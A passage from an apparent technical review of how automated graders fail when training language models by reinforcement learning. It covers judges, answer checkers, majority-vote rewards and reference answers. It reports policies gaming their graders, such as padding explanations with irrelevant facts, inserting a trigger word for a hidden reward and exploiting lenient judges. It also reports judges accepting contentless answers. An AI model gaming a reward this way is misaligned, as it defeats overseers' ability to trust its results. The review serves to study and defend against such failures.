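Using a correct checker at every tenth step also largely repaired the runs that had levelled off. Preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases, the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

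In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), the policy found a flaw without any seeding. The policy had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact calculation showed which facts mattered. One automatic grader checked that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite about eight facts when three were enough. The grader's score reached 0.94, while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

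An audit before training had revealed this weakness. The grader overrated explanations on average and preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time. A second grader, which checked only the decision, chose between explanations no better than chance, but the policy didn't exploit it by padding. This grader gave nearly every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps.

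### When a run shows no exploitation

Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policies never exploited their judges within 300 steps, but this is weak evidence that the judges were safe. At an exposure of 0.03, the timing formula predicts that exploitation begins after about 10,000 steps, although this extrapolates far beyond the data. A larger policy may also start exploiting its judge much sooner, as Huang and colleagues' unseeded 7-billion-parameter policy did with R1-Distill-Verifier after about 450 steps.

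Developers can also teach a model exploits by accident. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two of the six began exploiting their tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, but patterns with lower exposure can take hold in other settings. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the policy wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories at first and in 48% after 100 steps. With 128 responses per step, its initial exposure was about 0.2. The learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, which may explain the speed. The starting rate is also uncertain, because a single occurrence in 640 samples would give 0.16%.

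Patterns this rare are easy to miss. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses before each run, and a pattern absent from all of them could still have an exposure of 0.19, close to that of "Tuesday". In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely rare exploits were without taking huge samples. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were hundreds to 100,000 times too low because most exploits arose by accident from innocent reasoning, which the prepared openings didn't capture.

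The rest of the training setup also affects the timing. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs with known loopholes and found that when exploits filled half of the responses depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, as well as the initial exploitation rate. Putting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse. A timing formula fitted to one setup may therefore be badly wrong for another. However, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the typical onset for a larger one with an error of about 11%.

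## Can a judge without a reference protect itself by answering first?

A judge without a reference can largely protect itself by answering first if it can solve the question and a program can compare its answer with the policy's. The judge's answer then serves as the reference, so any mistake in it carries over into the reward. The policy's most common answer can also serve as the reference, but that method has tended to collapse in long training runs.

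### Writing an answer before comparing

Telling a judge to solve the question isn't enough. The ordinary prompt in Zhou's self-play experiment already included this instruction, and the judge still accepted most wrong answers. Zhou then used a firmer prompt, instructing the judge to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject the candidate if it was unsure.

In commit-first judging, the judge sees the candidate answer but must write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing the two. The candidate passes only if they match. In blind solving, the judge doesn't see the candidate answer until it has given its own.

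These are the results for Qwen3-4B as the judge of answers from the trained policy:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Instruction to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commit-first judging | 1.2% | 128 |
| Blind solving | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The 128 questions include about 90 wrong answers, so a 1.2% acceptance rate means the judge accepted roughly one of them. With blind solving, the judge also accepted 97% of right answers. Commit-first judging also worked for a Llama-3.1-8B judge, which accepted 3.5% of wrong answers on average over three seeds.

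Zhou says that the recompute and commit-first conditions differ only in whether the judge commits to an answer first. But after recomputing, the judge still decides whether to accept an answer and can accept one it disagrees with, whereas the commit-first condition accepts only answers that match the judge's own. Some of the improvement may come from this matching rule.

### The independence bound

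Suppose the policy says that the train ticket costs £40, when the right answer is £39.60. A judge that accepts only exact matches will accept £40 only if its own answer is also £40, which means that it got the question wrong too. Zhou turns this into a limit:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Solve accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right among those the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B's was about 93%, so it could accept at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The measured rate was much lower because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy, and there are many ways to be wrong. False negatives don't require a matching mistake, because the judge rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong.

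The inequality holds even for a judge that copies the candidate, provided its solve accuracy is measured with the candidate in view. If the judge answers without seeing the candidate, its answer stays the same however persuasive the policy becomes. A developer can therefore measure the judge's accuracy beforehand, without any candidates, and still rely on the ceiling during training.

Zhou also uses the bound to detect candidate influence. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be matching them against independent answers that are 93% right. The excess over the ceiling is 0.649, and a standard inequality from information theory then gives

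information from the candidate ≥ 2 × 0.649² ≈ 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits

This assumes that the judge solved the question and compared the answers, as the recompute prompt told it to. If it skipped the calculation, it had no answer of its own for the candidate to influence.

### Blind solving as the training reward

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with blind solving as the reward. Over three seeds and two rounds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers on the 128 test questions, which puts its true rate of accepting wrong answers below about 1% with 95% confidence. With ordinary scoring, the rate on the same questions had risen from 65% to 89%.

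The new reward prevented exploitation but barely changed the policy's maths accuracy. Two rounds of 128 questions are very little training, though, and even a reward based on the true answers had raised accuracy by only 3 points.

In a second test, Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B the blind solver. Over three seeds with 256 test questions each, the solver wrongly accepted answers to only one question, which was ambiguous. Only two of those seeds had led to exploitation under the ordinary reward, so the third provides little evidence on whether solving blind prevents it.

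Qwen3-4B also regraded the answers from the two exploited runs. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones when it scored them directly, but only 0.5% and 1% when it solved the questions blind. Part of the difference may be due to the token limits, since the blind solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge in this experiment had 256.

### When the judge can't answer

The bound gives less protection when the judge is less capable. For a judge that solves 30% of the questions, the bound is 70%, which is hardly any protection. Zhou's main experiment avoided this problem because restricting the policy's reasoning held its accuracy to about 20%, while the same model solved 93% as a judge. Developers who train a model at the limit of its ability won't have that advantage. Krumdick and colleagues found that self-written references helped little on questions the judges had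 got wrong.

The policy can also learn the judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge always wrongly gets £40 for the ticket, the policy earns a reward only by answering £40. As the policy learns such errors, the false-positive rate can climb towards the ceiling.

Zhou found that answering first helped an 8B judge but not a 1.7B judge on LiveCodeBench. Each judge sketched its own algorithm before picking the best of 16 programs. For the 8B judge, this cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The gaps were similar, at 23 and 66 points, when the judges had to write a complete, runnable program instead of a sketch.

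A 14B judge that answered first also ended with a gap of 23 points, so making the judge larger stopped helping. One likely reason is that two correct programs rarely match word for word, so the judge still has to decide whether they agree, and the independence bound no longer applies.

A strong judge can fail if it makes the same mistake as the policy. In Gozel's range-merging task, answering first would often have confirmed the error, because Claude Opus 4.8 tended to make it too.

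The method also needs an answer that can be matched. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so they are easy to match. A Countdown puzzle may have several valid solutions, and a judge that accepted only its own would reject the others. For these puzzles, checking the candidate's arithmetic is easier and fairer. Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work.

### The policy's majority answer as a reference

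In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a reference answer without a judge. The policy writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the reference. A program then gives a reward of 1 to responses that match the reference and 0 to the rest.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on a test's questions, without using the answers, raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly.

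At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong label can still produce correct rewards, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Suppose the policy answers the ticket question eight times, giving the wrong answer £40 twice, the right answer £39.60 once, and five other wrong answers once each. The label is £40, but those five answers still correctly get a reward of zero.

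The 92% overstates how safe the method is. In the example, five of the eight rewards are right, but both of the responses that training reinforces are wrong. Whenever the label is wrong, any answer that training reinforces for that question is also wrong.

Some of the gain may not come from the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. In another study they cite, the same model could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them before. Contamination can't easily explain all of the gain, because Zuo and colleagues also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%.

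### Why majority voting collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the policy did at least as well as one trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

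They explain this by following p, the share of the policy's responses that give the majority answer. If the policy fully optimised the reward in one update, with a KL penalty of strength β, the new share would be

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer of £40 that starts at 40% of responses would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates. Real updates are smaller, but p still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its share. The formula gives these results whether or not £40 is correct.

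He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward based on its confidence. Training changed the correctness of the model's most likely answer on only three problems. On the other 22, it strengthened the model's existing preference, right or wrong.

The size of the training set largely explains why these results differ from TTRL's. In runs of 600 steps, the policy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but exploited the reward with 512 or more. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. The starting model matters too. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model still received mostly correct rewards at the end of its run.

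The policy improved on other tests even when He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Some of the early gain from majority voting therefore doesn't depend on correct labels. It may come from making the model more consistent on problems where its most common answer was already right.

Taking a majority vote over more responses doesn't help when the policy favours a wrong answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from one where the policy favours the right answer but a wrong one wins the vote by chance. More samples reduce only the second kind. If a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, a single response is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68% of the time, and a majority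 of 25 about 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable, so developers generally can't detect it without outside information.

Average scores can also hide the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

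Even limited outside checking helps a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts the majority answer only if a formal proof supports it. It averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers. In another study, true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully instead of at random.

### Why solving helps one judge and misleads another

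Answering first protects a judge that has no reference, yet Zhao and colleagues suggest that solving the question makes some large judges accept empty responses when they do have one. These claims are compatible because a judge that answers first without a reference compares its answer with the candidate response, while the judges Zhao and colleagues describe compare theirs with the reference and ignore the candidate. Those judges therefore accept the response whenever they solve the question correctly.

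Zhao and colleagues' trial of written reasoning with majority voting also tests this hypothesis. If it is correct, there should be more false positives on easy problems than on hard ones. The table gives the percentage of contentless responses that each judge accepted, first with a one-word verdict and then with written reasoning.

| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
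| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

When they wrote out their reasoning, all four judges accepted the most on the easiest problems and the least on the hardest. The larger judge in each family also accepted more than the smaller one on every set. Both patterns fit the hypothesis. When they gave one-word verdicts, the Llama judges showed no such trend, so solving the question is a plausible cause of the error mainly in judges that write out their reasoning.

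Forbidding the judge to solve the question isn't a dependable remedy. General-Verifier's prompt includes this instruction, and the model still accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to most AIME problems. It is safer to have a program compare the candidate's final answer with the judge's own answer or with the reference.

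## How do the graders rank when they train a model on questions with known answers?

On questions with known answers, a judge that sees the reference answer usually gives a better reward than a judge of the same size that doesn't. A judge without the reference can match one with it if it is strong enough to answer the questions correctly on its own. An answer checker is harder to exploit than either kind of judge, but it can reject so many right answers that training fails.

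### Five kinds of grader on the same task

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared these graders in 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" earned 0.5, so with a perfect grader a policy did best by answering only when it was more likely right than wrong. The standard run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions from PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open.

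The answer checker compared the policy's answer with a list of accepted answers. The ordinary unanchored judges had 8 to 13 billion parameters. Each gave a probability that the answer was right and accepted it if the probability exceeded a threshold, normally 0.5. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, was also the reference-anchored judge, with the reference answer added to its prompt in an extra line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was a much stronger unanchored judge.

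The fifth grader was the policy's own majority vote. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the reference. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

As a gold check, they scored each trained policy from 0 to 100 by the same rules on about 750 new questions. An answer counted as right if the answer checker accepted it, or if Sonnet accepted it when shown the reference answer. They also asked the policies for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, none of which appeared in the training questions. The last two columns below give the share of these capitals that a policy knew before training on PopQA and refused to give afterwards. A "50% cut" is a threshold at which the judge accepts half of the untrained policy's answers.

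| Grader | PopQA: Qwen | PopQA: Llama | NQ-open: Qwen | NQ-open: Llama | Capitals refused: Qwen | Capitals refused: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | 50.7 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Answer checker | 71.4 | 83.7 | 55.1* | 59.8 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen judge with reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 61.3* | 65.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet, no reference | 72.8 | 84.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 9% | 11% |
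| Qwen judge, no reference, normal threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 50.2 | 61.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, no reference, 50% cut | 70.4* | 74.3 | 54.7 | 63.7 | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, no reference, 35% cut | 66.9 | 69.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 82% | 98% |

An asterisk marks an average that leaves out runs in which the policy ended up refusing nearly every question.

Comparing the two versions of the Qwen judge is the most direct test of the effect of a reference, because their prompts differ by one line. At the normal threshold, adding the reference raised the Qwen policy's score on PopQA by 7 points and the Llama policy's by 4. On NQ-open the gains were 11 and 4 points, although the 11 leaves out a run that collapsed. Without the reference, training against this judge was hardly better than no training. The results with the reference come from only eight runs, but scores were higher with it in all four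 comparisons.

Sonnet did about as well without a reference as the small judge did with one. A frontier model probably knows most of the answers to trivia questions, so the result is weak evidence about problems that the judge can't solve. Sonnet also contributed to the gold check, which may have slightly favoured the policies trained with Sonnet as the judge.

The policies gained surprisingly little from their graders' knowledge. Yue and Vance compared each policy with the untrained model following a simple rule. The untrained model samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where its answers agree least, as often as the trained policy abstains. Policies trained with the answer checker scored 0.8 points below this baseline on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained with the reference-anchored judge scored 1.0 above, but neither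 gain was statistically clear. Training mainly taught the policies to use their own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers. The grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred.

This explains how the policy's own vote could do so well. Across both policies and all three question sets, it scored only 0.2 points below the answer checker. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points lower because the policy was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. A stricter vote fixed this, but a developer would need some labelled questions to know it was needed.

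The majority-vote rewards in the previous section collapsed in long runs. Here, Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training, so a drifting policy couldn't change its own references. They also used a KL penalty and stopped after 120 steps. Their result doesn't show the method is safe at a larger scale.

### Lenient and strict judges

A judge the same size as the policy and without a reference answer gave a poor reward at any threshold. A low threshold accepted too many wrong answers, and a high one rejected too many right ones.

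The rewards show why. Suppose the policy's answer to a question has a probability p of being right. If the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, answering earns more than "I don't know" when

p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate > 0.5

Rearranging gives the accuracy at which answering starts to pay:

break-even accuracy = (0.5 − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

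For a judge that makes no errors, this is 50%. The table shows the formula's result for the Qwen judge's error rates on Llama's PopQA answers, next to what Llama did on new questions after training. The "matched cut" is the threshold at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer checker did.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Break-even accuracy | Llama answers wrongly | Llama says "I don't know" | Capitals refused |
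|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49% | 13% | 3% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Matched cut | 18% | 26% | 57% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| 50% cut | 6% | 42% | 85% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| 35% cut | 2% | 56% | Over 100% | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |

At the normal threshold, almost any guess was worth making, and Llama learned to answer everything. At the 35% cut, answering would never have been worthwhile if the judge had rejected right answers at random. Llama still answered 39% of the questions, because the judge rejected most right answers to some kinds of question and few to others.

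Yue and Vance also tried raising the reward for "I don't know" without changing the threshold. This largely avoided the lost capitals, but the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen judge then gave twice as many wrong answers as the one trained with the answer checker.

### Twelve verdicts that cost a category

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, it said "I don't know" in all six runs. It did the same for Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but still answered for Kazakhstan and the United States.

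The judge also rated these capitals as likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but the 35% cut required more than 98%. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

Yue and Vance tested whether so few verdicts could be the cause. They built a grader that copied another judge's rejections, then changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers, which they set by hand. When the grader accepted all twelve, Llama refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals it had known. That share rose to 85% when the grader rejected four and 97% when it rejected all twelve. The Qwen policy refused 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three cases.

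They repeated the test at the matched cut, where the grader was much more lenient. Llama refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted the twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. It said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of PopQA questions in both cases, so the twelve verdicts caused almost all of the loss.

Strictness alone also caused some of the damage. Yue and Vance made the answer checker reject right answers at random, often enough that the policies trained with it abstained as often as those trained with the strict judges. Llama then refused to answer 50% of the questions about capitals, and Qwen refused 19%. The rest of the damage came from the pattern of the judges' rejections.

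The policies also refused questions even when their judges would have accepted the answers. Among the capitals of former states that the Qwen judge would have accepted at the 35% cut, Llama refused 95%. Llama still knew most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

Overall accuracy and abstention rates don't reveal such a loss. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after random rejections. The strict judges changed which answers the policies withheld but not how many, so a developer would have to count refusals by kind of question to notice the loss.

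A jury didn't prevent the loss. Yue and Vance combined five unanchored judges by majority vote and set their thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of answers. The jury rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about capitals. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. A more lenient jury rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

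False negatives can therefore change how a policy behaves as well as slow its training. If the judge rejects correct answers because of their format, the policy can switch formats, but if the judge rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can avoid rejection only by not answering.

### Why wrong answers didn't spread

These runs are a weaker test of exploitation through false positives. The lenient judges rewarded many wrong answers, and the policies memorised some of them, but mostly as answers to specific training questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often.

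The wrong answers in Zhou's and Wang's experiments did fool judges on new questions. Those policies could write out their working, while the policies here had at most 32 tokens for an answer, too few for a persuasive argument. Policies did carry a habit over to new questions when the grader rewarded something that didn't depend on the question. One grader rewarded long answers even when they were wrong, and its policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

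The KL penalty also limited the damage. Without it, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions fell from 75% before training to 39% in two Llama runs with the lenient Qwen judge. Under the same conditions, Llama's accuracy fell by only about 3 points with an answer checker altered to accept 35% of wrong answers.

### When the checker rejects right answers

The answer checker did worst on NQ-open, where the list of accepted answers was so incomplete that the checker rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, compared with 4% to 13% on the other two sets. By the break-even formula, a policy then needs about 81% confidence for answering to be worthwhile.

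Four of the six Qwen runs ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to everything. These four policies had also lost knowledge. When Yue and Vance forced them to answer, they got 4% of the questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Llama refused 70% of new questions and scored below the untrained model.

A reference-anchored judge can accept right answers that the reference list omits, which probably explains its higher scores on NQ-open. But one of its two Qwen runs there collapsed too, and it lost much of its advantage at a strict threshold. At the 35% cut, the policies trained with it refused to answer about 24% (Qwen) and 73% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states.

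False negatives also matter when the policy can't abstain. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths responses that a popular answer checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were right. The most common cause of these mistakes was a difference in language, such as an answer that included words. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on hard questions chosen because the checker made such mistakes on them. Early in training, the checker accepted no responses to half of the questions, but only 35% had no right response. The policy learns nothing from a question with no accepted response, so these mistakes wasted training questions.

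Xu and colleagues added a small judge, TinyV, to recheck the responses that the checker rejected. This raised one model's average score over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% and the other's from 57.2% to 60.0%, and added 6% overhead to training. For the first model, nearly all of the gain came from a test whose answers are hard to check. Huang and colleagues saw the same design fail when the judge was exploitable. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown.

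Many of a checker's mistakes are trivial. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, producing 307,420 verdicts. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures, and a full stop at the end of a correct answer could be enough to cause one. Two settings of the same library disagreed on half of the rewrites, so naming the library alone doesn't fully describe a paper's reward.

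One of the four graders also had a flaw that looked exploitable. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Xin didn't train any models. A policy could probably learn to avoid the punctuation errors, but it has little to gain from the tolerance unless it often misses large numbers by one.

### When the reference is wrong

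Answer checkers and reference-anchored judges both depend on the reference answer. Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the effect of wrong reference answers on training in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers that the model itself had produced. On MATH-500, a standard maths test, the trained model came within 5% of one trained on the right answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong reference answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases a checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the right answer.

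After they removed those, the model trained on the remaining wrong references scored 8.5 to 10 points below one trained on correct references, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with random numbers as references lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model.

Smaller shares of wrong references did less harm. With 10% wrong, the model lost about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms with half of the references wrong. Some were designed for noisy rewards, but none reliably beat ordinary GRPO.

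The experiments also covered human mistakes in the references. In a random sample of 600 database queries from a widely used training set, 62% of the references were wrong. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original references than on corrected ones. Correcting the references was the only remedy that worked.

### Why a rising score isn't enough

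In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the right ones, so a developer who watched only the reward would have preferred the worse data. The policy could easily reproduce the wrong references because they came from the model's own mistakes.

A rising score on a separate test can also be misleading. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues discussed in the previous section, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three-quarters as much as true ones, but they often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

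Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the policy. They argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. This model often reasons by writing out code without running it, which seems to help it with maths. Random rewards raised the frequency of that habit from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model had seen the test. As noted earlier, they found that it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first part of each. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of them, and neither model could complete any problem from a newer test. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Correct rewards brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards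 quickly made the model worse.

Researchers still dispute why training with random rewards can raise test scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found such gains on models outside the Qwen family, and Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open. Whatever the cause, these gains mean that a higher test score after training doesn't prove that the grader was sound. A better experiment would include a run with random rewards, a second family of models, and a test newer than the models.

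Even then, the developer needs an independent check on correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a correction that audits some responses and adds the resulting feedback to the ordinary reward. In its experiments, this reduced the number of wrong responses the grader accepted and increased the number of right ones.

### The ranking

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and found the same broad pattern, with answer checkers rejecting too many right answers and generative judges accepting too many wrong ones. They cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

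For random errors, the strength of the learning signal depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which is also the denominator of the break-even formula. In Cai's comparison, J is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. A policy should learn if J is above zero, learn nothing at zero and get worse below it. False positives still cost more than false negatives at the same J. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, with J at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a faultless grader.

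Random errors can be fairly harmless for some models. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. J also doesn't capture errors that the policy can trigger, or false negatives concentrated on one kind of question.

These studies and the experiments in the earlier sections support the following ranking of graders for tasks with known answers, from most to least resistant to false positives.

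| Grader | Resistance to false positives | Cost in false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Very high, if the references are right | Low for plain numbers, high for answers that take many forms |
| Reference-anchored judge, trained to give a bare verdict and tested against empty responses | High so far, on few training runs | Low |
| Other reference-anchored judges | Good against ordinary wrong answers, often poor against empty ones | Low at a normal threshold |
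| Unanchored judge that answers first | Depends on how often it can solve the question | Rejects right answers wherever its own answer is wrong |
| Unanchored judge that grades directly | Poor, unless it is much stronger than the task requires | Low if lenient, high if strict |

The policy's majority vote is hard to place in this ranking because it did almost as well as an answer checker in Yue and Vance's short runs but collapsed in the longer runs described earlier.

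The rankings at the top and bottom of the table are better supported than those in the middle. Researchers have tested few hardened judges during training. The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

The best grader also depends on the form of the answers. If they are all whole numbers, a checker rejects few right answers and is very hard to exploit. If right answers can take many forms, the NQ-open runs suggest that a checker alone is a poor choice, even though it almost never accepts a wrong answer. A reference-anchored judge can accept the right answers that the checker rejects, provided the developer has tested it against empty and misleading responses and keeps a gold check running during training.

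## What can serve as a reference when many responses are acceptable?

On an open-ended task, a reference is only one example of a good response. Suppose someone wants a short message for a friend who has just failed a driving test, and the reference offers the friend a lift to work. A message that makes a kind joke instead may be just as good. Because a response can differ from the reference without being wrong, the grader has to decide which differences matter.

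Developers have several ways of turning such an example into a reward.

| Use of the reference | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Shown to the judge beside the candidates | Comparing well with the reference in the judge's opinion |
| Scored separately to set the scale | Getting marks as high as the reference's |
| Turned into a rubric | Meeting criteria drawn from the reference |
| Compared by text similarity | Using the same words or expressing a similar meaning |
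| Used through its probability | Reasoning that makes the policy more likely to write the reference |
| Used to train the judge | Being hard to tell apart from real references |

### Showing the reference to the judge

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested a prompt called RefEval. The judge gets an instruction, two responses and a reference, and picks the response that follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge must check each response's facts against the reference and consider how closely the response matches the reference. The prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference.

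RefEval was tested on 11 open-weight judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using references written by GPT-4o. The judges compared 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets in which people had marked the better response. With RefEval, the judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.3% for a basic prompt without a reference and 73.7% for a more careful prompt without one.

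Two older prompts that included the reference but gave little guidance on how to use it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Much of RefEval's advantage therefore came from its instructions.

Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Compared with a careful prompt without a reference, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

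Using several references instead of one helped only slightly. When the judges voted over verdicts based on five references from different models, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3%.

Shi and colleagues also made two of the five datasets less open-ended. They left brainstorming and open questions out of one, partly because these tasks are more subjective, and kept only the pairs of summaries on which all the annotators agreed in the other. The accuracy figures therefore mostly describe tasks where people agree on which response is better.

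### Training with and without the reference

Shi and colleagues then trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, for about $40 in total. They first trained each model to imitate the references, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then wrote five new responses to each instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself. The best and worst responses became a training pair for DPO.

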